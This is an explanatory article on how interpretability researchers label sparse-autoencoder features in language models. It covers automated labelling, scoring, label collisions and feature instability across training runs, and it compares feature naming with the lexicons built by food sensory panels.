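# Building Shared Vocabularies for Model Features That No Existing Human Concept Fits

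## How model features get their labels, and what a tasting panel does instead

Mechanistic interpretability tries to understand what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do by studying the numbers they compute between input and output. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that recur across many inputs, and give each one a short name in ordinary language, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "plural nouns". But ordinary language may have no name for some of what a network has learned. Food scientists had a similar problem describing smells and textures, and they developed trained tasting panels to build the vocabulary they lacked.

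### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, the activations, and changes the list at every layer. A single unit, meaning one position in the list, often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the list hard to interpret one unit at a time. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more features than it has units. On this account, each feature has its own direction, a fixed pattern of proportions across the whole list, that barely overlaps with the others.

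A feature is a direction or unit inside a model that becomes active on some recurring pattern in the input. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also requires that a feature's activity predict the presence of some concept and causally affect how the model handles that concept. The survey defines a concept broadly, as any distinct and reusable unit of information, whether or not people can describe it.

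The standard tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a commercial model of the AI company Anthropic. Write $x$ for the activations at one layer. An encoder first works out how active each feature $i$ is:

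$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

The weights $W^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ and the offset $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ come from training, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations from whichever features are active:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$$

Here $F$ is the number of features in the dictionary and $W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small on average:

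$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i\|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises feature activity and so keeps most features at zero on any given token.

A toy case shows the tradeoff between reconstruction error and the penalty. Suppose the model has only two activations, $x = (3, 4)$, and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses those same directions as its weights, with offsets of −5, −5 and −0.5, and the decoder's offset is zero. Before ReLU the three results are 3 − 5 = −2, 4 − 5 = −1 and 1.8 + 3.2 − 0.5 = 4.5, so only the third feature is active. The reconstruction is 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6), which has a squared error of 0.25. The first two features, with activities of 3 and 4, would rebuild $x$ exactly, but the penalty would be $7\lambda$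 instead of $4.5\lambda$. For any $\lambda$ above 0.1, the single feature gives the lower loss.

Real dictionaries are much larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 features were active on a token. These totals overstate how many features need names, because some never fire. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a training recipe that holds the share of features that never fire to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million for GPT-4. It also calls the entries "latents" and reserves the word "feature" for what the model represents, because SAE users still have to establish that the two match. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*,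 gives the usual range as 100,000 to 10 million features per model. At five minutes per feature, a person would need about 83,000 hours to label a million.

### From activating examples to a scored label

Language models therefore do most of the labelling. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-4 texts that strongly activated single neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and had it write a phrase describing each neuron. To test a phrase, they asked GPT-4 to predict from the phrase alone how active the neuron would be on each token of a text. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or better out of 1, according to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of the methods that followed. Other groups soon applied the method to SAE features, which tend to be easier to describe than neurons.

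Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, published an open-source version with three steps. They first ran the model and its SAE over ten million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature was active. In one dictionary of 131,000 features, about 15% never fired on this sample and about 30% fired no more than 200 times, so a labeller may have few or no examples of a rare feature.

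In the second step, a language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, received 40 activating examples for each feature and was asked to say briefly what they had in common. Each example was a 32-token snippet of text on which the feature was active, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. For a feature active in phrases like "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", the label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change, often indicating a return".

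The third step tests the label. A judge, again a language model, sees the label and a mixture of new texts, and picks out the ones it thinks activate the feature. The detection score is the judge's success rate. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts per feature in their comparisons, so guessing would score about 0.5. The label "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" scored 0.95. A label that began "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts" scored 0.68, as expected for a description that fits most sentences. They estimate that labels for a million features cost about 200 dollars to write and close to 6,000 dollars to score by detection, with 100 texts per feature.

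The choice of examples shapes the label. Many interfaces show the strongest activations first, but when Paulo and colleagues generated labels from those alone, the labels were concise and specific but missed much of what the feature did at lower strengths. Labels generated from examples across the whole range covered more but were sometimes too broad to mean anything. Detection scores also match human judgment only partly. When human raters judged how well 81 labels fitted particular texts, the rank correlation between their ratings and the detection scores was 0.59. The correlation was somewhat higher, at 0.69, for fuzzing, a related test in which the judge must also say whether the right tokens are marked. Templeton and colleagues instead had Claude 3 Opus grade how well the label fitted the text, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match).

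Newer methods change either the model that writes the phrase or the information it works from. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates the phrase from the feature's decoder direction. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a model specifically to write these phrases, and in its case studies the existing labels on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, tended to be broader than the new ones. All of these methods still produce ordinary language, and the people who will use the phrases have usually had no part in choosing them. Feldhus and Kopf observe that researchers in this field ask humans to evaluate descriptions less often than researchers in neighbouring parts of language research.

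### What researchers do with a label

Labels matter because, as McCann points out, researchers treat them as referents that stand for the features in later work, rather than just as captions. They do this when they draw circuits, which are diagrams of the parts of a model that jointly produce a behaviour, and when they audit a model for signs of, say, deception. They also do this when they steer a model, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes, to push its behaviour one way or the other.

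Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show how a reasonable label can mislead someone who steers by it. A feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct was most active on texts in which an AI disclaims having feelings or experiences, so "AI self-disclaimer" was the natural label. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. When the feature was turned up to a moderate setting, the model took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and at the highest setting the disclaimers disappeared, although the label would lead one to expect more of them. Many of the philosophical answers were partly garbled, so that case alone would be weak evidence. Steering a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B-it in the negative direction produced a cleaner switch, to a collective "we". In both cases, the label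 described the texts that activated the feature but not how the feature affected the output.

Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that was easy to describe by its effect, which was to make the model produce words related to reputation. But the inputs that activated it had no simple description, so its label scored only 0.6 on detection.

Barez and colleagues warn that a language model that writes every label can repeat the same systematic error in all of them, whereas a group of human investigators would err somewhat independently. When an auditor searches a dictionary of features for "deception", a wrong label can bring up an irrelevant feature or hide a relevant one. Even an accurate label is an unreliable way to identify a feature, because one label may fit many features, which McCann calls descriptive collision, and a second training run may yield a different set of features.

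### The descriptive sensory panel

Tasters have long worked with perceptions that they can tell apart but cannot reliably name. People detect and discriminate odours very well but have great difficulty identifying them, according to the review *The impact of expertise in olfaction*. Most people correctly name about half of the everyday smells they are given, such as peanut butter or cinnamon, as Croijmans and Majid (2016) report in *Not All Flavor Expertise Is Equal*. They asked 22 wine experts, 20 coffee experts and 21 novices to describe five wines and five coffees, and measured agreement on an index where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same first descriptor. Wine experts scored 0.09 for the smell of wine, and novices scored 0.03. Coffee experts agreed no more about coffee than novices did, even though describing coffee is part of their job. Much of the difficulty seems to come from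 a lack of suitable words, since speakers of Jahai, a language of the Malay Peninsula with a dedicated smell vocabulary, name odours as easily as colours. Croijmans and Majid conclude that people need training in the language as well as in the perception.

A descriptive sensory panel gives that training to a small group of screened panelists. First, they generate a lexicon by tasting or smelling a wide range of samples, proposing terms, and merging or discarding them until they agree on a list with definitions. Suwonsichon (2019), in *The Importance of Sensory Lexicons for Research and Development of Food Products*, reviews such lists for products from apples to cat food, including one of 110 terms for brewed coffee. Second, terms are given reference standards, which are fixed samples that show what a term means and often how strong a given rating is. Third, the panelists calibrate by practicing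 and discussing until they use the terms and the scale in the same way. Finally, agreement checks test whether they do. Hwang, Hwang and Kim (2026), in *A Standardized Aroma Lexicon and Sensory Wheel for Characterizing Aroma Quality*, used all four steps for *doenjang*, a Korean fermented soybean paste. Seven panelists smelled 81 pastes and settled on 80 terms. The standard for "medicinal" was an adhesive bandage, with a strength of 1.5 on a 15-point scale. After about 30 hours of training, the panel's ratings distinguished between pastes on every term and varied little when repeated. Because the final data did not record which panelist gave which rating, these results show that the panel as a whole was consistent, but not how closely its members agreed with one another.

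Labelling a model feature usually involves some of the same elements. Activating examples resemble reference standards, and a detection score shows whether at least one judge can use the label. But no agreed set of examples fixes what the label means, its readers haven't practised applying it, and a good score from one judge doesn't show that a second would apply it to the same texts. The comparison may also be limited because panelists smell the paste before they have a word for it, whereas nobody perceives a feature. A labeller has only texts, activation strengths and the effects of steering, and has to infer what they share.

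The question is how researchers could name a feature that matches no existing concept so that different people, and the model, use the name for the same thing. The sensory panel suggests a procedure, but its track record is with food. No published study appears to have run such a panel on model features, so the case for borrowing the method has to rest on separate experiments that each bear on one part of it.

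## When no existing concept fits a feature

A word fits a feature when people who know the word, and nothing else about the feature, can tell which new texts activate it. Recall and precision measure this fit. Recall is the share of texts activating the feature that the word applies to. Precision is the share of texts the word applies to that activate the feature. No existing concept fits when every word or short phrase already in use has low recall or low precision. Both measures depend on how strongly a feature must respond before it counts as active. They also cover only which texts activate the feature, and its effect on the model's output may need a different word.

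An explanation with high recall can score well even when its precision is poor. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the explanation "stop" scored highly. Suppose 100 texts out of 1,000 contain "stop" and the feature is active on 10 of those. "Stop" then has perfect recall but only 10% precision. In a detection test with 100 activating texts and 100 random others, only about 9% of the others contain "stop". A judge who relied on the word would classify about 191 of the 200 texts correctly, for a score of about 0.95.

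### Five kinds of misfit

Sometimes a long description fits a feature but no short name exists. Paulo and colleagues' feature for phrases like "were forced to retreat" may be an example, since its label ran to at least twelve words and no familiar term replaces them. An agreed short name with a definition would solve the problem.

A familiar word can also match a feature only in part, leaving out some texts that activate the feature and covering others that don't. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity tracked fairly well how positive or negative a sentence was. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that what the unit responds to probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. They don't say what the differences are, so the example doesn't show how large the mismatch is.

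In other cases, a familiar word is accurate but too broad to distinguish one feature from another. Templeton and colleagues looked up the features most active on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" and listed five. One was for that bridge and another for the word "bridge" in several languages. The others responded to phrases involving "Golden Gate", to the word "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges, and to the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. "Bridge" would be a defensible label for at least three of the five, so a reader could not tell from the label which feature was meant.

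People may learn to recognise a group from examples without being able to describe it, just as they can recognise a smell they can't name. There may also be groups that people can't learn at all, because they can't perceive what the members share.

### Telling the cases apart

No published test appears to separate all five cases, but one could be built by combining parts of existing experiments. Three groups of people would judge the same pairs of new texts, picking the text in each pair that activates the feature. The wrong answer would be a random text in half of the pairs and, in the other half, a text that activates a near neighbour, meaning another feature that is active on similar material. The first group would see ten activating examples, the second would read a description of any length, and the third would get only the best existing word or short phrase. The third group would also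 answer yes or no to single texts, which would show whether the word covers too much, leaves too much out, or both.

| Case | People with examples | People with a full description | People with the best existing word |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing word fits | Succeed | Succeed | Succeed |
| Long description, no short name | Succeed | Succeed | Fail, and no candidate word comes close |
| Partial overlap | Succeed | Succeed | Reject some of the feature's texts and accept other texts |
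| Too coarse | Succeed | Succeed | Accept the feature's texts and its neighbours' texts |
| Learnable but not describable | Succeed | Fail | Fail |
| Not learnable | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Features won't always fit neatly into one row. A feature often has both a long description and a coarse word, as with "bridge". People may also be able to tell a feature's examples from random texts but not from near neighbours. They have then learned a family of features rather than the one in question, and could reliably use at most a name for the family. A finding of "not learnable" applies only to the people tested and the examples they saw.

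### Groups of images that match no label

The best evidence on learning without names comes from images. *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) examined whether people could make sense of image groups derived from two systems, SeLa and MoCo, that had learned from photographs without labels. SeLa sorts images into groups as it trains. MoCo doesn't, so the researchers ran a clustering algorithm on its internal representations. Each system yielded 3,000 groups.

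In each test a participant saw ten images from a group and then two new ones, of which only one belonged to the group. The participant had to choose the one that belonged. Write $\mathcal{X}_c$ for the group, $\hat{\mathcal{X}}_c$ for the ten examples, $x_0$ for the new image from the group and $x_1$ for the outsider. A coin flip $z$, either 0 or 1, decides which image comes first, and $h$ is the participant's guess at $z$. Learnability is the proportion of correct guesses:

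$$C(\mathcal{X}_c) = \mathbb{E}\left[z = h(\hat{\mathcal{X}}_c,\, x_z,\, x_{1-z})\right]$$

The expression in brackets counts as 1 when the guess is right and 0 when it is wrong, so someone guessing at random would average 50%. For describability, a written description $D_c$ replaces the ten examples and everything else stays the same:

$$C(\mathcal{X}_c, D_c) = \mathbb{E}\left[z = h(D_c,\, x_z,\, x_{1-z})\right]$$

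Neither measure involves asking participants whether they find a group meaningful. In earlier studies, people named a group or said whether it had a common theme, and researchers had no way to mark these answers right or wrong.

Laina and colleagues also measured how well each group matched ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 labelled classes. Their measure, purity, is $1 - H/\log 1000$, where $H$ is the entropy of the group's ImageNet labels, which grows as the labels become more mixed. Purity is 1 if all the images share one label, about 0.5 for an even mixture of 32 labels, and about 0.4 for an even mixture of 63. A group with a purity between 0.4 and 0.5 is therefore a very poor match for any single class.

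The researchers tested ten groups from each band of purity, and 20 ImageNet classes for comparison. Each group or class had 20 tests with three participants per test, so each percentage below is based on about 600 answers for a band and about 1,200 for ImageNet. In the near-neighbour tests, the outsider came from the group whose average representation was closest.

| Groups | Purity | Examples, random outsider | Examples, near-neighbour outsider | Description written by a person |
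|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 0.3–0.4 | 89.8% | 56.8% | 78.3% |
| MoCo | 0.4–0.5 | 93.8% | 63.2% | 95.0% |
| MoCo | 0.9–1.0 | 99.2% | 74.8% | 98.5% |
| SeLa | 0.3–0.4 | 71.8% | 55.3% | 84.2% |
| SeLa | 0.4–0.5 | 94.2% | 60.0% | 95.3% |
| SeLa | 0.9–1.0 | 98.8% | 72.2% | 98.8% |
| ImageNet classes | – | 99.0% | – | 95.6% |

Groups that matched ImageNet badly were still easy to tell from random images. In the 0.4–0.5 band, people who read a description did as well as people who saw examples. So people can still understand a group that doesn't match a fixed list of labels. One SeLa group consisted of babies, but ImageNet has no class for babies, and the most common ImageNet label in the group was "bassinet". The images in another group seemed to share a material, felt, but the automatic caption was "tennis ball". English has words for both groups, so the problem was the label list in the first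 case and the captioning system in the second.

People found it much harder to tell a group from its near neighbours. They scored only 72% to 75% even on the purest groups, which suggests that strange concepts explain little of the difficulty. The systems had three times as many groups as ImageNet has classes, so they had often split one concept into several groups, and a group's nearest neighbour could show almost the same thing. Some of the splits were visible, such as indoor and beach volleyball, or portraits and full-body views of snow leopards. In many others, people could learn the broader concept from ten examples but couldn't tell which of its groups an image belonged to.

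Only the lowest band includes a possible example of groups that people can learn but not describe. For MoCo, participants scored 89.8% with examples and 78.3% with descriptions, a gap of 11.5 points. A small gap is normal, since there is one of 3.4 points even for ImageNet classes described by their ordinary names. But participants scored 83.7% with automatic captions for the same MoCo groups, so nearly half of the gap may come from the particular descriptions people had written, and a better description than either may still be possible. For SeLa, participants scored 12.4 points higher with descriptions than with examples. Laina and colleagues explain that a phrase like "low quality photo" can help people see what to look for when a handful of blurry images doesn't. In such a case the problem is the examples, and the group counts as one that people can describe.

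They did not report describability scores against near neighbours, the comparison that matters most for a label. They also ran their tests on whole groups of photographs, not on the features of a language model.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports a similar test for language models, without descriptions. A person saw five short texts, four of which activated a feature, and had to pick the one that didn't. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The two researchers did the judging themselves, on 56 features from SAEs trained on the small model SmolLM2 135M. They picked correctly 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the four texts came from the top of the feature's activation range. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. The low-scoring features may be ones people can't learn, though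 each feature had only ten to twenty trials.

Paulo and Belrose reject the idea that an interpretable feature must have a meaning that fits in a short phrase. In their view, a feature is interpretable if a person can grasp it intuitively and so tell texts that activate it from texts that don't. Their results give this some support. People's success at spotting an intruder, a text that activated a different feature, had a correlation of only 0.50 with the detection scores of the features' labels, so people could recognize some features from examples even though the labels scored badly. This isn't yet evidence of features that nobody could describe, because a language model judged the labels while people judged the examples, and some of the labels may have been poor. The intruders also came from features chosen without regard to similarity, so they weren't near neighbours of the feature being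 tested.

### One label on many features

If people struggle to tell neighbouring groups apart even with examples in front of them, short labels are likely to distinguish them poorly too. McCann measured how often labels fail in this way, using 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand in two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The features had only 235 distinct labels. About 82% shared a label with at least one other feature, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns".

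McCann expresses the loss in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. Suppose someone picks one of $N$ features at random and reveals only its label. If $n_a$ is the number of features with label $a$, the information that the label gives about the feature's identity is

$$I(F;A) = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to identify a feature. The sum is the average number of bits still needed after someone reads the label.

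Identifying one of eight equally likely features takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Suppose four of the features are labeled "plural nouns", two "pronouns", one "dates" and one "French text". "Dates" and "French text" each identify a single feature. "Pronouns" leaves two candidates, or 1 bit of uncertainty, and "plural nouns" leaves four, or 2 bits. The average uncertainty is $\frac{4}{8} \times 2 + \frac{2}{8} \times 1 = 1.25$ bits, so the labels provide an average of 1.75 of the 3 bits.

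For the 722 real features, the labels supplied 6.65 of 9.50 bits, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features. (The counts that McCann gives for the two models add up to 747, and the single duplicate he mentions doesn't explain the difference, but 25 features more or less would hardly change the picture.)

A useful label has to distinguish a feature from others and let people predict when it will be active. Templeton and colleagues' catalogue number for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, 34M/31164353, identifies the feature perfectly but doesn't help readers predict its activity.

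The calculation also ignores that someone who comes across a "plural nouns" feature usually knows where in the model it is. The 101 features were spread over 18 combinations of layer and component, so knowing the location would leave five or six candidates on average. McCann concedes that some of this repetition could be harmless, because a model may carry the same concept through several layers. But location doesn't always help, since all ten features labeled "she" were at one location, as were all nine labeled "he".

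Many of these labels are too coarse, and the labellers apparently knew it. Nearly three quarters of the labels had three words or fewer. The labellers added notes to 70 features, and 39 of those notes contained a qualification such as "mostly" or "except". Notes on "plural nouns" features mentioned algebra, scientific writing and multiple languages. The short labels left out at least some distinguishing information that was easy to put into words.

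### Whether the corpus exaggerates the problem

The 722 features come from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which looked for the features that contribute most to a chosen behaviour, so they are not a random sample. One behaviour was making a verb agree with its subject, as in "the teachers are". Another was guessing a person's profession from a biography, with training data in which gender predicted the profession. Features for singular, plural, "he" and "she" were therefore bound to turn up often. Two of the agreement circuits in Pythia, for sentences with different structures, shared over 85% of their features. The Gemma labels probably have a similar origin, since *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) mentions work from 2025 that found agreement circuits in both models.

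The published counts allow a rough correction for the selection. Of the fifteen most common labels, thirteen concern singular or plural forms, and those thirteen labels cover 307 features. Removing them leaves 415 features and 222 labels. The average number of features per label drops from 3.07 to 1.87, and the labels provide about 86% of the required bits, up from 70%. However, 69% of the remaining features share a label. Removing the largest clusters would improve the figures for any corpus, so this correction probably overstates the effect of the selection.

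Collisions also occur outside grammar. In Laina and colleagues' study, image groups received automatic captions, but only 2,136 of the 3,000 captions for SeLa were different, and only 2,070 of the 3,000 for MoCo. "Dogs playing in the grass" described 21 SeLa groups. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined public SAEs for Llama 3.1 and found it difficult to tell thematically similar features apart.

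The problem is probably worse than the corpus indicates, for two reasons. First, McCann counts only identical strings as collisions, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different labels, as do "promotes plural verbs" and "predicts plural verbs". Second, the corpus is much smaller than a full dictionary. Identifying one feature in a million takes about 20 bits, and 235 labels can supply at most 7.9. A larger dictionary would attract more labels, but it would be hard to distinguish all its features with short phrases built from common words. The figure of 101 features for one label results from how the researchers chose the features, but the general problem doesn't depend on that choice. Nobody has measured how large the problem is for machine-written labels across a whole dictionary of text features.

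### Scoring a label against its neighbours

A detection score can't reveal a collision. If two features have the same label and are active on the same test texts, the judge sees the same material for both, so their scores must be identical.

McCann's proposed remedy, the discrimination score, tests a label on the texts where similar features disagree. For a feature $f$, the procedure first finds the $k$ features most similar to it. Similarity here is the number of texts on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. For each neighbour $g$, it then draws pairs of texts: $t^+$ activates $f$ but not $g$, and $t^-$ activates $g$ but not $f$. A judge $J$ sees only the label $E(f)$ and estimates, for each text, the probability that $f$ is active. The score is the proportion of pairs in which the judge gives $t^+$ the higher probability, averaged over the neighbours:

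$$S_{\mathrm{disc}}(f, E(f)) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{D}(f)} \Pr\left[\,J(t^+, E(f)) > J(t^-, E(f))\,\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}(f)$ is the set of neighbours. If $f$ is active on plural nouns in algebra and $g$ on plural nouns in recipes, one pair might be "the roots of the equation" and "the carrots in the pan". The label "plural nouns" gives the judge no reason to prefer either text, so the score should be around 0.5. The label "plural nouns in algebra" would bring it close to 1.

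As written, the formula counts a tie as a failure, so a judge who gave both texts the same probability would push the score towards 0. Counting ties as one half would fix this. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, a feature needs 32 comparisons, which McCann estimates would take roughly 32 times as much compute as a detection score. He also suggests an alternative that needs no extra comparisons: dividing the detection score by the number of features that have the label. That would cut a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to less than 0.01, whether or not the other 100 features were likely to cause confusion.

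The discrimination score is in effect Laina and colleagues' describability measure with near neighbours as the outsiders, a test they did not run. McCann has published the procedure but no results from it. A low score would not always mean that the label is bad, because an SAE may have split one concept into two features with no meaningful difference between them, and no label could separate those. Repeating the test on the same pairs with examples in place of the label would show whether people can see any difference.

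### The argument for new words

Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that humans and machines divide up the world differently, and conclude that people should coin new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts. Their examples include a surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016, and concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that four grandmasters managed to learn. These examples make it plausible that some machine concepts are new to people, but they don't show how common such concepts are. The image experiments suggest that many groups without a ready-made label are quite familiar. Hewitt and colleagues also expect even apparently shared concepts to differ on close inspection. That may well be right, though it is also true of any two people. The difference matters in practice if it leads someone to make wrong predictions, which tests of precision and recall can measure.

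"We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary" treats understanding and controlling AI as a communication problem, in which people need to refer to machine concepts and convey their own. This describes steering and auditing well, but some useful work needs only a rough idea of what a feature does. Marks and colleagues inspected 67 features in a classifier that was meant to tell professors from nurses but had come to rely on gender. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the task and switched them off, which raised the classifier's accuracy at predicting profession from 61.9% to 88.5% on a balanced set of biographies. They only had to recognise that a feature had to do with, say, gender, and didn't need a more precise term for it.

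The argument also depends on finding the right level of abstraction. A complete account of a network's computation is too detailed to be useful, and a summary of its behaviour leaves out too much. Successful words fall between these extremes, because people stop using words that apply too rarely or to everything. This requirement is sensible, and it is a reason not to name every feature, since many would be too specific for people to reuse their names. But it doesn't favour new words over old ones.

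On this view, existing words also encourage people to see human ideas where there are none. Calling the sentiment unit "sentiment_M", with M for machine, would remind researchers that its meaning remains open. The "AI self-disclaimer" feature showed that the danger is real, but Hewitt and colleagues offer no experiment in which a new name made anyone more careful. A name that still contains the word "sentiment" may not change much. A wholly invented name avoids the false association, but readers can't understand it until someone teaches them its meaning. Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it.

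Hewitt and colleagues' last premise is that new words can combine with the rest of the language. Someone with a word for a model's concept of a good answer could ask for an answer that is good in that sense but short. Catalogue numbers and long descriptions are poorly suited to such combinations. This premise is the strongest, and they began testing it with specially trained tokens.

They discuss the objection that the gap will close by itself, because larger models trained on more data keep acquiring more human concepts. They reply that the gap narrows only while machines are catching up with people, and that it will widen once machines surpass them. They add that people will probably never be able to reason about adversarial examples, inputs in which a seemingly meaningless change alters a model's response. The reply is only partly convincing, since a system can outperform people by applying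 familiar concepts faster or more consistently. But the objection still fails, because many of a model's concepts would lack a name even if people could understand all of them. For example, anyone can understand a feature for the word "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges, but English has no word for it.

A more serious objection is that existing words already suffice, because a longer description can always do the job. Hewitt and colleagues largely concede that such a description may exist for any concept, but they answer that having to use it every time would be crippling. Without the word "house", people would have to explain the idea at each mention, and they could never have formed "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is persuasive as an argument about effort, and it means that the case for new words doesn't depend on finding concepts that language can't express. There is little evidence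 that such concepts exist. But everyone who uses a new word has to learn it first, so a new word is worthwhile only for a feature that people discuss often and can't identify in a few ordinary words. Many features have labels that are merely too broad, and adding a qualifier such as "in algebra" to those labels takes much less effort than learning a new word.

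## Whether there is a stable feature to name

A new word also needs to name a feature that recurs. If a feature appears in one SAE but not in another, its name is useless to anyone using the second. The name may also describe a quirk of the first SAE's training run rather than anything in the model.

### Four meanings of "the same feature"

In the narrowest sense, two references are to the same feature if they give the same catalogue number in the same SAE's dictionary. That number doesn't identify the same feature in another SAE, because each training run orders its features arbitrarily.

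A second possibility is a similar direction in another training run. Researchers usually measure this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and count 0.7 or more as a match. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions at each layer, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.7 is therefore far above chance, but the directions are still about 46 degrees apart. Features with similar directions tend to activate on similar texts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared two SAEs for GPT-2 and found that, above a cosine of 0.5, similarity of direction accounted for 87% of the variation in how similarly two features activated.

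Several features from one run may also span the same subspace (the set of all mixtures of their directions) as features from another run, even if no two directions match. Finally, two features may have the same effect on the model's output. Steering with identical directions at the same layer has identical effects, but quite different directions can also push the output the same way.

### How often a feature reappears

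The most thorough measurements concern similar directions. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. Each was a TopK SAE with 16,384 features, meaning that it kept only the $k$ most active features on each token, with $k = 64$. All 96 used the same billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the seed, the number that determines the random starting weights.

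The researchers took one SAE as the anchor and looked for each of its features in the other $N = 95$. Write $e_i^{(0)}$ for the decoder direction of feature $i$ in the anchor and $e_j^{(k)}$ for that of feature $j$ in the $k$-th other SAE. The estimated reappearance probability is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

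The expression after the sum is 1 if the other SAE contains a match and 0 if it doesn't, so a feature with matches in 19 of the 95 SAEs scores 0.2.

The mean was about 0.75, but few features were near it. About 52% were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. (Elsewhere in the paper, the figures for the same layer and dictionary size are 45% and 8%.)

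Unstable features mostly responded to the surface form of words. Their machine-written labels included "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words", whereas stable features had labels such as "the phrase 'no longer' and related negated continuations". Among features whose labels scored above 0.7 on detection, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy from the labels alone. But well over half of the unstable features, about 1,000, had labels that scored above 0.7, so a high detection score is poor evidence that a feature will reappear.

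Unstable features also had little effect. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues more than made up for this difference by switching off four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions than removing the stable ones.

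### Naming a region instead of a direction

An unstable feature is not necessarily noise. For example, one run might find three features with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might find (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). No cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so no features match by the usual test. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space, just with different axes.

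Gerasimov and colleagues found that, in GPT-2, the main dimensions covered by one SAE's unstable features also accounted for most of the variation among another SAE's unstable features, which suggests that the two sets share a subspace. They then built artificial data from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the directions lying in a single plane. SAEs trained on these data recovered the other 80 directions almost perfectly with every seed. The 20 in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, although the SAEs recovered much of the plane.

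In such a case, the name should go to the region. Leask and colleagues mention a group of GPT-2 features that together represent the days of the week as a circle. "Day of the week" would be a sensible name for the plane containing the circle, and a particular day would be a position in that plane. A direction that one SAE happened to learn in the plane might not deserve a name.

The evidence from GPT-2 doesn't yet identify regions ready for naming. The unstable features spread over the equivalent of roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable features. A region that large can't correspond to one concept, so someone would first have to find small, coherent regions inside it. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that their artificial example shows one way instability can arise, and that unstable features may not all arise that way.

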